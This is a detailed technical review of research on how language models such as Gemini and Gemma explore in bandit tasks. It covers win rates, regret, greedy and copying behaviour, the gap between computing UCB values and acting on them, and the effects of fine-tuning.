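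With normally distributed rewards, telling two arms apart takes as many pulls in the hard tasks as in the easy ones. The program draws each arm's mean from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then draws rewards around that mean with the same σ, which is 1 in the easy tasks and 3 in the hard ones. Tripling σ therefore triples the gaps between the arms' means as well as the noise.

The two contextual tasks use MovieLens, a public collection of about a million film ratings from 6,040 people. In each of 200 rounds, a new user arrives and the model recommends one of the 10 or 30 most-watched films. To get a rating for every user and film, the researchers approximated the ratings table using five numbers for each user and five for each film. The prompt gives the user's five numbers along with their age, gender, occupation and county. The reward is a linear function of the five numbers,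 as LinUCB, the version of UCB for contextual bandits, assumes.

Nie and colleagues tested two small open Google models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 9B, and two larger commercial ones, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the bigger, more expensive Gemini 1.5 Pro. They ran each model 30 times on each task at temperature 1. Every prompt printed in the paper includes a hint to balance exploration and exploitation. Those with the raw history also include an instruction to answer without explanation, so they leave out the chain of thought requested twice in GPT-4's successful prompt.

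The paper is inconsistent about the size of the ordinary tasks. One sentence gives 10 arms with 200 rounds and 30 arms with 1,000 rounds. Everywhere else these tasks have 5 or 20 arms, and 10 and 30 are the numbers of films in the other kind of task, so the sentence almost certainly mixes up the two. The length of the five-arm tasks is harder to settle. The same sentence implies 200 rounds, but the UCB episodes that the researchers generated for five arms lasted 300. On PyPI's *BanditBench* page, where the researchers distribute their code, the example task from the paper has five arms and 1,000 rounds. The difference matters because an agent that has abandoned the best arm loses about five times as much reward over 1,000 rounds as over 200.

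Cost helps explain why the researchers tested no reasoning models. They estimated that running one agent on all 16 ordinary tasks at early 2025 prices would cost about 83 dollars with Gemini 1.5 Flash, but about 16,700 dollars with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of the time.

### What the win rate counts

Rewards in the 16 tasks are on different scales, so averaging them would be misleading. Nie and colleagues use a win rate instead. They treat each combination of a model and an aid as a separate method, and on each task they compare its total rewards in 30 runs with those of every other method. A method wins a comparison if its mean is higher and the difference is significant at the 5% level in a t-test. A method's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins across all tasks.

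The ordinary bandits had 32 such methods plus UCB, and each was compared with the 32 others on 16 tasks, for a total of 512 comparisons. The contextual tasks had 14 methods plus LinUCB, and each win rate there is based on only 28 comparisons.

Unlike regret, a win rate ignores the size of a difference, so a method can win often while its regret grows linearly, as long as the other methods do worse. A win rate also depends on which methods are compared. Of the 32 methods, 14 use a Gemma model, and nearly all of those do badly. A method that beat every Gemma method on every task and never beat anything else would have a win rate of 14/32, or 44%. Gemini 1.5 Pro with the raw history scores 45.5%, which may mean little more than that it does better than Gemma. UCB scores 90.6%, and an exact copy of it would score no higher, because comparisons between the two would mostly end without a winner.

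### A summary, and then the UCB terms

The first two aids change only how the prompt presents the history. The table shows how each format would record six rounds of clothing recommendations by the model, with shortened item names.

| Format | History after six rounds |
|---|---|
| Raw history | Mittens, reward 0; overcoat, reward 1; blazer, reward 0; overcoat, reward 0; jacket, reward 1; apron, reward 0 |
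| Summarized history | Mittens: 1 time, average 0. Overcoat: 2 times, average 0.5. Jacket: 1 time, average 1. Apron: 1 time, average 0. Blazer: 1 time, average 0. |
| Algorithm-guided support | Mittens: 1 time, average 0, exploration bonus 0.70, exploitation value 0. Overcoat: 2 times, average 0.5, exploration bonus 0.49, exploitation value 0.5. Jacket: 1 time, average 1, exploration bonus 0.70, exploitation value 1. (Apron and blazer as for the mittens.) |

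The rest of the prompt describes an assistant for an online shop, lists the five items, gives the hint and ends with a request for the next choice.

Algorithm-guided support adds two numbers per arm to the summary. The exploitation value is the arm's average again, and the exploration bonus is the second term of the UCB formula, calculated here with C = 0.5. To follow UCB exactly, the model only needs to add the two numbers for each arm and pick the arm with the largest total, which here is the jacket at 1.70.

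The table gives the win rates in the ordinary bandits, in percent.

| History format | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 7.6 | 10.5 | 27.7 | 45.5 |
| Summarized | 10.5 | 5.3 | 34.8 | 60.0 |
| Algorithm-guided | 4.9 | 4.1 | 32.2 | 59.6 |

The summary raised Pro's score from 45.5 to 60.0 and Flash's from 27.7 to 34.8, so summaries can also help models other than GPT-4 and on tasks other than the button task. But it halved Gemma 9B's score, from 54 wins in 512 comparisons to 27. Nie and colleagues call a history format sufficient if the best possible agent using it can match, in the long run, the average regret of the best possible agent using the raw history. A summary of an ordinary bandit meets that definition. But the definition only concerns the best possible agent, so a weak model may still do worse with a sufficient format than with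 the raw history.

More surprisingly, all four models scored lower with the UCB terms than with the summary alone, although Pro's difference of 0.4 points is negligible. If Pro had added the two numbers and picked the option with the largest total, it would have played like UCB and scored about 90. It scored 59.6, so it often did something else, and not for lack of information. A likelier reason is that the printed prompts contain no instruction to add the numbers. They contain only labels, one for exploration and one for exploitation, and an instruction to balance the two. The researchers did not test a prompt that states the rule, so the experiment does not show whether Pro could have followed it.

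Nie and colleagues suggest that the support matters most when there are many arms. Flash's results fit this. Compared with the raw history, the UCB terms raised its score from 21.9 to 37.9 with 20 arms and lowered it from 33.6 to 26.6 with five. Pro's score, however, rose more with five arms (from 48.0 to 67.6) than with 20 (from 43.0 to 51.6).

### UCB's choices as examples and as training data

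The other two aids show the model what UCB does without giving the formula, so they would also work with an algorithm whose workings nobody has written down.

In the first, the researchers place five UCB episodes in the prompt, before the model's own history, and tell the model to use them as hints. Each printed example contains a history, a question asking what to choose next, and UCB's choice.

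In the second, they fine-tune the model on UCB's choices, which they did only with Flash. They ran UCB for 50 episodes on an easy task (five videos, gap 0.5, 300 rounds) and for 50 on a hard one (20 clothes, gap 0.2, 1,000 rounds). Every round provides one training example, which makes 15,000 examples from the easy task and 50,000 from the hard one. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi\left(a_t^{\text{UCB}} \mid \phi(H_t^{\text{UCB}})\right)\right]$$

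where $H_t^{\text{UCB}}$ is the history of a UCB episode up to round t, $\phi$ is the format in which the prompt presents it, and $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to UCB's next choice. The loss is small when the model finds UCB's choices likely. UCB responds differently as evidence accumulates, so a model that imitates it well should also learn within an episode, with its weights fixed again.

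The table shows Flash's win rates with both aids. The processed history is a summary, with or without the UCB terms. Flash's examples or training data used the same format as its own history.

| Flash with | Raw history | Processed history |
|---|---|---|
| No examples or training | 27.7 | 34.8 (summary), 32.2 (UCB terms) |
| Examples from the easy task | 27.5 | 50.2 |
| Examples from the hard task | 15.2 | 43.0 |
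| Fine-tuning on the easy task | 54.5 | 10.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the hard task | 65.6 | 28.3 |

Examples in the prompt helped only with a processed history, while fine-tuning helped only with the raw one.

The paper gives three different accounts of what the processed history contained. The main results table labels both the 50.2 for examples and the 28.3 for fine-tuning as algorithm-guided, while the discussion describes both as summarized. An appendix list of all the methods gives summaries for the examples and UCB terms for the fine-tuning. This list is the most credible account because it records each method's training task and format separately. If it is right, the examples and the fine-tuning used different processed formats, so the results do not show how well fine-tuning on plain summaries would have worked. The reversal between raw and processed histories holds under all three accounts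 and with both training tasks.

This is partly because the model has to learn from examples in the prompt on the spot. If an example lists hundreds of separate rewards, the model has to work out the counts and averages before it can see why UCB chose an arm, whereas a summary gives them alongside the choice. Fine-tuning provides tens of thousands of examples, enough to train the model's weights to extract what matters from a long list.

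This explains why the raw history does no harm in training, but not why it does so much better there. Nie and colleagues suggest that full sequences contain richer information about the strategy. However, UCB's next choice depends only on each arm's count and average, and a summary contains both. The raw history also shows the order of the earlier choices, so a model may learn to imitate UCB partly by continuing the pattern it sees, though nobody tested this. The poor result with the UCB terms is even stranger. In that format, the correct answer is always the arm with the largest sum, yet fine-tuning on the easy task left Flash with a score of 10.4, far below its score without any training.

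Examples lowered Pro's score from 45.5 to 39.1 with the raw history and from 60.0 to 56.4 with the summary. The researchers suspect that hand-made examples disrupt the chain of thought in larger models. But the prompts with examples printed in the paper ask for an answer without explanation, which leaves little reasoning to disrupt. Those prompts might also confuse a model because the question in each example mistakenly asks for a letter from A to E, although most or all of the arms have other names.

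After fine-tuning on the hard task, Flash scored 65.6, above the larger Pro's best score of 60.0. Some of its learning also carried over to larger tasks. After training only on the easy task with five arms, Flash scored 48.4 on hard tasks with 20 arms, compared with 34.0 for Flash with a summary but no fine-tuning. These scores measure reward, and the published counts of how often each arm was pulled leave out the fine-tuned model. Only later work on Qwen 2.5 showed how imitating UCB affects exploration itself.

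### Contextual bandits, where a summary is hard to write

An average for each film would ignore the user, and an average for each user and film would save no space. With 30 films and 200 rounds, the model recommends each film about seven times on average, so it has to generalize from one user to another.

LinUCB does so by fitting a linear regression for each film. The data for each regression can be summarized in a five-by-five table of sums of products and a list of five more sums. Without duplicates, this comes to 20 numbers per film, or 600 for 30 films, and none of them means much until a program has solved the regression equations. Nie and colleagues thought a language model would find such numbers hard to interpret and did not test them.

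Algorithm-guided support avoids the problem because the program does the regression. For each film a, the prompt gives the two terms of

$$x^\top \hat\theta_a + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top (D_a^\top D_a + \lambda I)^{-1} x}$$

where x contains the current user's five numbers and $\hat\theta_a$ the estimated effect of each of them on the rating. The rows of $D_a$ are the users who have already received the film, I is the identity matrix, α sets how strongly the rule explores, and λ keeps the estimates stable when there are few data. The first term is the predicted reward. The second is the bonus, which is larger if few similar users have received the film.

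With the raw history, Flash won none of its 28 comparisons and Pro won two. Supplying the LinUCB terms raised Flash's win rate to 46.4% and Pro's to 64.3%. The next table shows Flash's results when the researchers varied the format of its own history separately from the format of the examples or training data.

| Flash with | Raw history at test | LinUCB terms at test |
|---|---|---|
| No examples or training | 0.0 | 46.4 |
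| Examples with raw history | 3.6 | 42.9 |
| Examples with LinUCB terms | 10.7 | 60.7 |
| Fine-tuning with raw history | 28.6 | 64.3 |
| Fine-tuning with LinUCB terms | 28.6 | 89.3 |

The best score, 89.3 (25 wins out of 28), is close to LinUCB's 96.4 (27 out of 28). Unlike in the ordinary bandits, fine-tuning worked better here with the processed history, perhaps because a model learns to average a list of rewards more easily than to carry out 30 regressions.

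That score overstates what Flash learned, which was mainly to use numbers that almost give the answer. A program still had to run LinUCB's regressions in every round, and one more line of code would have added the two terms and made LinUCB's choice. When the terms were missing at test time, fine-tuned Flash won only 28.6% of its comparisons, whichever format it had trained on. Harris and Slivkins found a similar limit when they asked models to choose the best action from a contextual history. Summaries in the prompt improved the choices, but the models still did worse than a simple linear regression.

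These two tasks may also require little exploration. In the example prompt with ten films, the exploration value is the same for every film in each round shown, even for a film that the model has already recommended twice. This is because the user numbers are so small, with the squares of a user's five numbers adding up to about 5/6,040, or 0.0008, on average under the method that produced them. Recommending the same film to all 200 users would add only about 0.17 in total to the diagonal of the matrix. Because the researchers set λ to 1, this would shrink the film's bonus by less than 8%. If the scored runs used the same scale, the bonus hardly distinguished one film from another, and LinUCB chose almost greedily by predicted reward.

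### The share of best-arm pulls

For the ordinary tasks with rewards of 0 and 1, Nie and colleagues also report, as percentages, the share of all pulls so far that went to the best arm and the least-pulled share × K from the 2024 test.

| Agent | Best-arm share after 100, 500 and 1,000 rounds | Least-pulled share × K after 100, 500 and 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 32.7, 58.7, 65.0 | 82.3, 27.8, 15.3 |
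| Flash, summary | 9.3, 10.4, 10.7 | 10.2, 2.1, 1.1 |
| Flash, UCB terms | 14.4, 16.3, 16.8 | 11.3, 2.3, 1.1 |
| Pro, summary | 15.1, 21.8, 23.5 | 79.0, 20.6, 10.5 |
| Pro, UCB terms | 11.9, 21.6, 23.9 | 73.8, 18.9, 9.5 |

UCB's best-arm share rose from 33% to 65%, while the share for Flash with the summary stayed near 10%. Random choice would pick the best arm 20% of the time with five arms and 5% with 20, or 12.5% if both task sizes count equally. By this measure, Flash with the summary did no better than chance over 1,000 rounds. Its win rate of 34.8% is consistent with that because many of its opponents were Gemma models.

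Flash's score for the least-pulled arm fell by a factor of about ten as the number of rounds rose by a factor of ten, which is what happens when an arm gets no more pulls. Flash had stopped pulling at least one arm by round 100 and almost never returned to it. This is the same early settling seen in the 2024 test.

Pro failed differently. In the first 100 rounds it spread its pulls almost as evenly as UCB, which gave it evidence about every arm, but it made little use of that evidence. The cumulative shares imply that Pro with a summary pulled the best arm about 25% of the time both between rounds 250 and 500 and between rounds 750 and 1,000. UCB's share rose from 68% to 72% between the same two periods.

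### A curve fitted to regret

To describe how regret grows, Nie and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's cumulative regret after T rounds:

$$f(T) = \frac{\lambda_1 (\log T)^{\alpha}}{\Delta_{\min}} + \beta T + \lambda_2$$

Here $\Delta_{\min}$ is the gap. The other four parameters are fitted, and only $\lambda_2$ may be negative. This α is unrelated to the one in LinUCB. The first term describes regret that flattens out. With α = 1 it grows like the logarithm of T, as UCB's regret does for a fixed task, and a larger α makes it grow faster. The second term describes regret that grows linearly, by β per round. A good explorer should have a β of zero and a small α.

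By this measure, the two Gemma models had linear regret with nearly every aid. Pro came close to sublinear regret with the summary or the UCB terms. Fine-tuned Flash had sublinear regret, with a lower α. Fewer methods reached a β of zero on the hard tasks than on the easy ones.

A β of zero is weak evidence on its own that an agent is still improving, because the first term can look linear over a short horizon. If α is about 6.6, $(\log T)^{\alpha}$ doubles between rounds 500 and 1,000, just as linear regret would. The curve can therefore fit an agent that has stopped improving even when β is zero. The researchers report that the fit tends to push either α or β to zero, whichever describes the trend less well, so the two have to be read together.

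Pro's nearly sublinear regret is also hard to reconcile with its choices. In the tasks with rewards of 0 and 1, all the weaker arms have the same mean, so each pull of a weaker arm adds the same amount to expected regret: the gap between that mean and the best arm's. At the end, Pro was still missing the best arm in about 75% of rounds, no less often than after round 250. Its average regret over those tasks was therefore growing almost linearly, and the favourable fit can hold for only some of them. The paper doesn't report how often fine-tuned Flash chose the best arm, so its regret curve can't be checked in the same way.

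## Gemma 2 under RL fine-tuning: greediness, copying and knowing without doing

BanditBench showed that Gemini 1.5 Flash soon stopped trying some arms, but did not explain why. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied and colleagues looked for causes of such behavior in Gemma 2, a family of open Google models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They identified three failures. The models favored the best arm they had tried over untried arms. The smallest model copied whichever arm appeared most often in its history. The largest often computed the UCB values correctly but then did not pull the arm with the highest value.

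The researchers then fine-tuned the two smaller models with RL. The 2B model explored more but still left about half the arms untried in the ten-arm task. Making the models try every arm once at the start worked better.

### The tasks

The arms are 5, 10 or 20 coloured buttons, and an episode lasts 50 rounds. The prompt contains the raw history and an instruction to reason briefly before choosing. The model can write up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) per round.

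The program draws each arm's mean from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then draws normally distributed rewards around that mean with a standard deviation σ of 0.1, 1 or 3. Only the noise changes between these settings, so a larger σ makes the task harder, unlike in the tasks of Nie and colleagues. The main results use σ = 1. With ten arms, the best arm's mean is on average 0.54 above the second best, about half the standard deviation of a single reward.

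To diagnose the failures, the researchers ran each model on 64 different bandits. If a response named no valid arm, the program pulled one at random. With ten arms, this happened in at most 3.2% of rounds for any model, often only in the first round, when the history was empty and the model answered "random".

### Greediness

With ten arms, the 2B model tried 40% of them on average over 50 rounds, and the 9B and 27B models tried 65%. The models stopped trying new arms after about ten rounds. A random agent would also try 65% of the arms in ten rounds, but it would try nearly all of them by round 50. Without a chain of thought, all three models tried only about 25%. With 20 arms, even the larger models tried only 45%.

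Schmied and colleagues trace this to the probabilities that the models give to each arm. In one example history, blue has returned 1 three times, green 0 once and red 2 once, and seven buttons are untried. When the history contains rewards like these, all three models put too much probability on arms that have already given a reward. The researchers evaluated the models at temperature 0, where a model always gives its most likely answer, so even a moderate preference for a familiar arm can keep a model from ever trying the others.

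The effect of low coverage on regret depends on the number of arms. Suppose rewards had no noise and an agent tried some randomly selected arms once each, then stayed with the best of them. With ten arms, trying all ten would give a regret of about 15 over 50 rounds. Stopping after six or seven would raise it to about 20, and stopping after four would raise it to about 30. With 20 arms, trying all 20 would give a regret of about 37, but stopping after nine would lower it to about 32, because trying every arm takes up so much of a short episode.

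The low coverage is therefore a clear mistake with ten arms but not with 20. The prompt tells the model that it has 50 rounds, and the 9B and 27B models ended the 20-arm task with less regret than UCB. The researchers attribute this to the short episode, because they consider 50 rounds too few for 20 arms. The short episode is a reason not to count the lower regret as a success, but it also weakens the 45% coverage figure as evidence of failure.

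The stall in coverage itself is well supported. In 100-round runs with ten arms, coverage by the 2B and 27B models stayed flat in the second half. The 2B model still stalled when the researchers changed the order of the instructions and the history in the prompt. Coverage also levelled off in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 models. With 20 arms, the best Qwen model tried 35% of them and the best Llama model tried 65%.

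Larger models did not always explore more. Qwen 2.5 7B tried more of the ten arms than the 14B version. Numbering the arms instead of naming them after colours raised Gemma 2 27B's coverage of ten arms from 65% to almost 90%.

### Copying the most frequent arm

A model that keeps pulling one arm may be choosing it for its rewards or just continuing the pattern in its prompt. To tell which, the researchers needed histories in which the most frequent arm was not the best. They generated histories of 2 to 10 random pulls on ten arms, then repeated the last entry up to 100 times. For each history, they recorded the probability the model gave to every arm, which took about 25,000 calls per model.

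They sorted the model's choices into three groups: the arm with the best reward so far ("greedy"), the most frequent arm ("frequent"), and any other arm. If the most frequent arm also had the best reward, they counted the choice as greedy. The model therefore passed over a better arm in the same history every time it made a "frequent" choice.

The 2B model chose the frequent arm 96% of the time and became more certain of it with more repetitions. The 27B model chose it only 14% of the time and became less certain with more repetitions. It mostly picked the arm with the best reward instead, so it largely avoided copying but was still greedy.

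The 96% is an average over 0 to 100 repetitions, but an episode has only 50 rounds. For 0 to 10 repetitions, the share was about 70%. Copying could still do harm early in a real episode, because each copied choice adds another repetition to the history and makes the next copy more likely. An arm that the 2B model happened to pull a few times at the start could then remain the most frequently chosen, regardless of its rewards.

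Larger models also repeat actions in some tasks. *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) tested leading models of that year on Phoenix, an Atari shooting game in which holding down the fire button produces only one shot. The models tended to repeat their last action, so they fired very little, and none did better than random play.

The cause of the copying is still uncertain. The 2025 preprint of *LLMs are Greedy Agents* attributes it to supervised pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Small models trained to imitate recorded behaviour show a similar tendency to copy previous actions. The final version adds that small models' limited capability may also be a cause. This is reasonable, since the 27B model also learned by predicting text but rarely copied.

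### The knowing-doing gap

A model has a knowing-doing gap if it fails to act on what it knows. Researchers had already described such gaps in language models that play games. In *BALROG*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) tested language models on NetHack, a dungeon game. GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, although it correctly identified rotten food as dangerous when asked. Models also often left the dungeon soon after the start, which immediately ends the game, even though they predicted this outcome correctly when asked in a separate conversation. Ruoss and colleagues point to a similar contrast in chess, where models can describe expert play in detail but rarely beat even a very weak opponent.

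In these examples, the question and the game were in separate prompts. A model may answer a question about rotten food correctly without mentioning the danger in its reasoning during play. Schmied and colleagues therefore tested knowledge and action in a single response. They asked the 27B model to write down the UCB algorithm, calculate the value of every button, and choose according to those values. The model had up to 2,048 tokens per round and played 64 bandits for 50 rounds each. They left out the two smaller models because those had too much trouble with the calculations and the required format.

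The researchers counted the model as "knowing" if it gave the highest value to the button with the highest true UCB value. The values themselves could be wrong, because the model struggled with logarithms and square roots. The researchers then classed each action as "optimal" if it had the highest UCB value, "greedy" if it had the highest value among the buttons tried so far but was not optimal, and "other" in all remaining cases. The table gives each combination as a percentage of all rounds.

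| Calculated values | Greedy | Optimal | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1 | 21.6 | 10.6 | 90.3 |
| Incorrect | 7.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 9.8 |

The paper gives the share of correct calculations as 87% in the main text and 89% in an appendix, but the top row of this table adds up to about 90%. It also reports the share of greedy choices as both 58% and 64%. The 58% is a share of all rounds, although the text describes it as a share of rounds with correct calculations. The share of those rounds is 58.1/90.3, or 64%. Dividing by 87 instead would give 67%, so the match with the reported 64% suggests that the table is right and the 87% is an error. When its calculations were correct, the model followed UCB only 24% of the time.

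UCB gives every untried arm an infinite value. Once the agent has tried every arm, the best tried arm is also the optimal one, so pulling it counts as optimal rather than greedy. A choice can therefore count as greedy only while at least one arm is untried, which means that in every one of the greedy rounds (58.1%), the model passed over an untried arm for a familiar one. This result is largely the same greediness in a different test, although the paper's conclusion calls its three failures independent.

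It also makes the test for knowledge easy to pass. While an arm is untried, the model only has to write infinity next to it, and mistakes in the other values do not matter.

The paper prints one full response. After 11 rounds, the model has pulled blue four times and green seven times, and has never tried the other buttons. It writes a correct UCB formula and calculates 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green. (The formula actually gives 1.58 and 1.62.) It puts infinity for the other buttons. In the next line, it names green as the button with the highest value and presses it. Afterwards it explains that green scores higher because more observations make its average more reliable, although in UCB more observations make the bonus smaller.

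In this response, the model lists values good enough to identify the right choice, but it draws the wrong conclusion from them, and its action matches that conclusion. The researchers count this as knowing because they check only the list. If most of the 58.1% look like this, the model usually fails by drawing the wrong conclusion from its values, not by ignoring a correct decision. The paper does not report how often the model named the right button and pressed another.

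Misunderstanding the instructions probably does not explain the model's behavior. In preliminary runs, the researchers told the model to prioritize untried buttons and added that an infinite value is always better than a finite one. They report similar results with these prompts but give no numbers.

*PaperGuide* (2026), a study of small models that read scientific papers, reuses the test with three arms. Qwen 2.5 7B identified the right arm in 13.7% of steps and pulled it in 41.6% of those. A model trained for efficient paper reading did slightly better, with 16.5% and 50.3%. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so both models probably often failed to produce usable values. That leaves a small and unrepresentative set of steps for measuring the gap between knowing the right arm and pulling it.

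A knowing-doing gap could also arise because a model cannot choose actions at random. In tests reported in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), leading models could convert random samples from one standard distribution to another but failed to generate random samples themselves. Such a model might be unable to follow Thompson sampling even if it understood the rule. This inability does not explain Gemma's errors, because UCB involves no random draws and, by the stated definition, any untried button would have counted as correct.

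Tests like this one do not show how much the gap between knowing and doing hurts performance. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) makes this point about existing evidence from single decisions with a known right answer. The Gemma test counts passing over an untried arm as the same error in round 5 as in round 50. In the last round, though, the model loses no reward by choosing a familiar arm that is good, because it cannot use anything it learns then, even though it has still failed to follow its instructions.

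### Training on the model's own reasoning

Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned the 2B and 9B models on the models' own reasoning, using a pool of 512 bandits. Before each set of updates, the model played one 50-round episode on each of 16 bandits selected from the pool, which produced 800 responses. The model sampled its responses at temperature 1 so that its reasoning and choices varied.

Each response earned the reward of the arm it chose. If a response contained no valid choice, the program pulled a random arm and subtracted 5 from the reward. Training was stable with penalties between 1 and 10 but unstable with a penalty of 100. The models soon learned to produce only valid answers.

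The training then scored each response by its advantage, A, which is the sum of the rewards from that round to the end of the episode minus a baseline, an estimate of what the model would normally earn. Because later rewards count, a pull that earns less now can still get a positive advantage if it leads the model to a better arm. The training can therefore reward exploration without any instruction to explore.

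Finally, the training changed the weights to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It maximized

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\right) - 0.05\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)\right], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(z \mid c)}$$

Here c is the prompt and z is the whole response, including the reasoning and the choice. The ratio ρ is the response's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Until the model plays new episodes, clipping removes the incentive to raise a good response's probability, or lower a bad one's, by more than 20%. This keeps a few lucky rewards from changing the model too much. The last term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities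 have moved from the original Gemma model's, and it discourages large changes.

RL fine-tuning assigns the same advantage to the reasoning and the choice, so if a response leads to high rewards, all of its reasoning becomes more likely, whether or not it was sound.

The researchers trained each model for 30,000 updates and tested it on bandits outside the training pool.

### What the training changed

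On ten arms, training raised the 2B model's coverage by 12 percentage points, to about 52%. Coverage fell during the first 10,000 updates and then rose. On 20 arms, the gain was 13 points. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that training mostly made their agents better at exploiting and could make them give up on arms too soon. Both findings can hold, because coverage measures only whether the agent has tried an arm at least once. Schmied and colleagues did not report suffix failures, so their results do not show whether the trained model was more likely to return to an arm that had started badly.

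After 30,000 training updates, the 2B model still explored less by this measure than the untrained 9B and 27B models, which reached 65% coverage.

Fine-tuning also reduced copying. For histories with 0 to 10 repetitions, the share of frequent-arm choices fell from 70% to 35%, while the share of "other" choices rose from 8% to 35%. Greedy choices, the remainder, rose only from about 22% to 30%, so most of the lost copying was replaced by choices of arms that were neither the most frequent nor the best so far. The published shares do not show whether those arms were untried or poor. Across histories with up to 100 repetitions, the trained model still chose the frequent arm 67% of the time, down from 96% before training.

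Training lowered the 2B model's regret at all three noise levels and for every number of arms. The result for the 9B model is unclear. The researchers report in the main text that training lowered its regret, but they note in an appendix that the untrained 9B model did better in the same comparison. They suggest that the trained model explored more and that 50 rounds were too few for the extra exploration to improve its results. They did not test this explanation in longer episodes, since their 100-round runs used only untrained models.

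According to the abstract, the training also narrows the knowing-doing gap, but the paper contains no measurement of this. The researchers gave the UCB test only to the 27B model, which they did not fine-tune on bandits.

On the contextual film task, the 2B model improved from roughly random performance to about LinUCB's level. As explained in the previous section, this kind of task may need little exploration, so the gain could come from learning to use the user data in the prompt.

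### Trying every arm first, and a bonus for new arms

The training relied on variation in the model's own reasoning to produce exploratory choices. The researchers also tested seven ways of adding exploration on the ten-arm task, some with both trained and untrained models.

The simplest, called try-all, worked best. The program makes the agent pull each arm once at the start, as UCB does, and then the model chooses. Regret fell for all three model sizes, and according to the preprint, the 27B model almost matched UCB. During training, the program attached a fixed sentence to each forced pull, saying that the arm was untried and worth exploring, so that the model could learn from these pulls too.

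This fits the UCB test, where most of the 27B model's errors came from passing over an untried arm, since try-all leaves no arm untried. Schmied and colleagues conclude that the models can choose well once they have some information about every arm, and that their main weakness is gathering it.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Greedy also starts by pulling every arm once, yet it often abandoned the best arm on the hard instance of the 2024 test. The researchers compared their models only with UCB and random choice. Without a comparison with Greedy, we can't tell whether a model with try-all would return to an arm after one bad reward or just did about as well as Greedy does in 50 rounds.

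The researchers also single out an exploration bonus, which added 1 to the reward during RL fine-tuning whenever the model pulled an arm for the first time in an episode. With the bonus, the 2B model's coverage rose from about 50% under ordinary training to 70%, slightly above that of the untrained 27B model. Its regret also moved closer to UCB's.

A bonus of 1 is large in this task, where an arm's mean reward is 0 on average and the best of ten arms has a mean of about 1.54. With the bonus, trying a new arm yields more reward in that same round, on average, than choosing most familiar arms. The model can therefore learn to try new arms without learning that the information is useful later. This habit works well for ten arms and 50 rounds, but the calculation for 20 arms suggests that it could reduce total reward when there are many arms and few rounds.

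The five other additions had less effect on regret than try-all:

- ε-greedy, with ε = 0.1, brought only small benefits. The researchers tried other rates too but found it hard to get good coverage without raising regret.
- Context randomization shuffled the names of the arms before every round and translated the model's answer back. It was also a check on whether the models simply preferred common colour words such as "blue".
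- A context summary followed the raw history instead of replacing it.
- Self-correction showed the model its own first answer and asked it to try again.
- Self-consistency generated 16 responses and took the most common choice. A majority vote tends to remove unusual choices, which makes it an odd tool for exploration, and the researchers also experimented with sampling from the 16 answers instead.

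### The role of reasoning

The chain of thought mattered as much during training as before it. When the researchers trained the 2B model to answer without reasoning, it barely reached the level of the untrained model with reasoning. Written reasoning also adds variety during training, since different lines of reasoning can lead to different arms.

Longer reasoning helped further. The researchers trained the 2B model with limits of 16, 64, 256 and 512 tokens per round. With 16 or 64 tokens, it learned to write short explanations that avoided the penalty for a missing answer but did not improve its choices. With 512, it matched the trained 9B model, and its responses became longer during training. But at 500 tokens per round, an episode of 50 rounds uses up to 25,000 tokens, and generating the episodes can take up most of the training time.

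The researchers also fine-tuned the 2B model on 32,000 UCB episodes, once with only UCB's choices and once with its calculations written out as reasoning. Both versions reached about the same regret as UCB. The 2B model can therefore represent a good exploration rule for this task without written reasoning, although RL on the model's own rewards did not produce one. Similarly, Flash improved in BanditBench after imitating UCB on raw histories.

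### Tic-tac-toe

The researchers also tested the training on a text version of tic-tac-toe, where, unlike in a bandit, each choice affects the situation the agent faces next. A win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. They trained the 2B model for 12,000 updates against three kinds of opponent: one that moved at random, one that used Monte Carlo tree search (a method that simulates many possible continuations before each move), and one that chose between the two at random.

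Against the random opponent, the model's average score rose from 0.15 to 0.75. The researchers interpret 0.15 as winning 15% of games, but losses count −1, so it means that wins exceeded losses by 15 percentage points. Against tree search, which they treat as an optimal player, the average rose from −0.95 to 0. The model went from losing almost every game to drawing on average, which is the best possible result against perfect play when the game starts from an empty board.

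These scores depended on a list of the legal moves in the prompt. Without the list, the trained model averaged only 0.45 against the random opponent. The researchers compare the list to try-all, because in both cases the model chose well only after the program gave it information it would otherwise have had to find for itself.

Tic-tac-toe tests planning more than exploration. The board is fully visible, so a player never has to make a bad-looking move just to learn something. The result supports the training method in general but adds little evidence about exploration within an episode.

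Schmied and colleagues chose the game because leading models had struggled with it in tests by Ruoss and colleagues. Models such as GPT-4o had trouble beating a random opponent in those tests, though OpenAI's o1 reasoning models reached expert level when they saw the board as text. The prompts left out the rules, so the models had to infer them from recorded games, whereas the Gemma prompts explained the board and the moves.

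### Small models and short episodes

Most of the explanations come from experiments on models that were small even in 2024. The researchers trained only the 2B and 9B versions on bandits. For the larger models they tried LoRA, which needs less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights, but it did not improve the models' choices. They expect their findings to carry over to larger models, and they found low coverage in Llama 3 70B. But they tested frequency bias and the UCB calculation only on Gemma, and copying had nearly disappeared at 27B. The o1 results in tic-tac-toe are another reason not to assume that failures in small models persist in models that reason at length.

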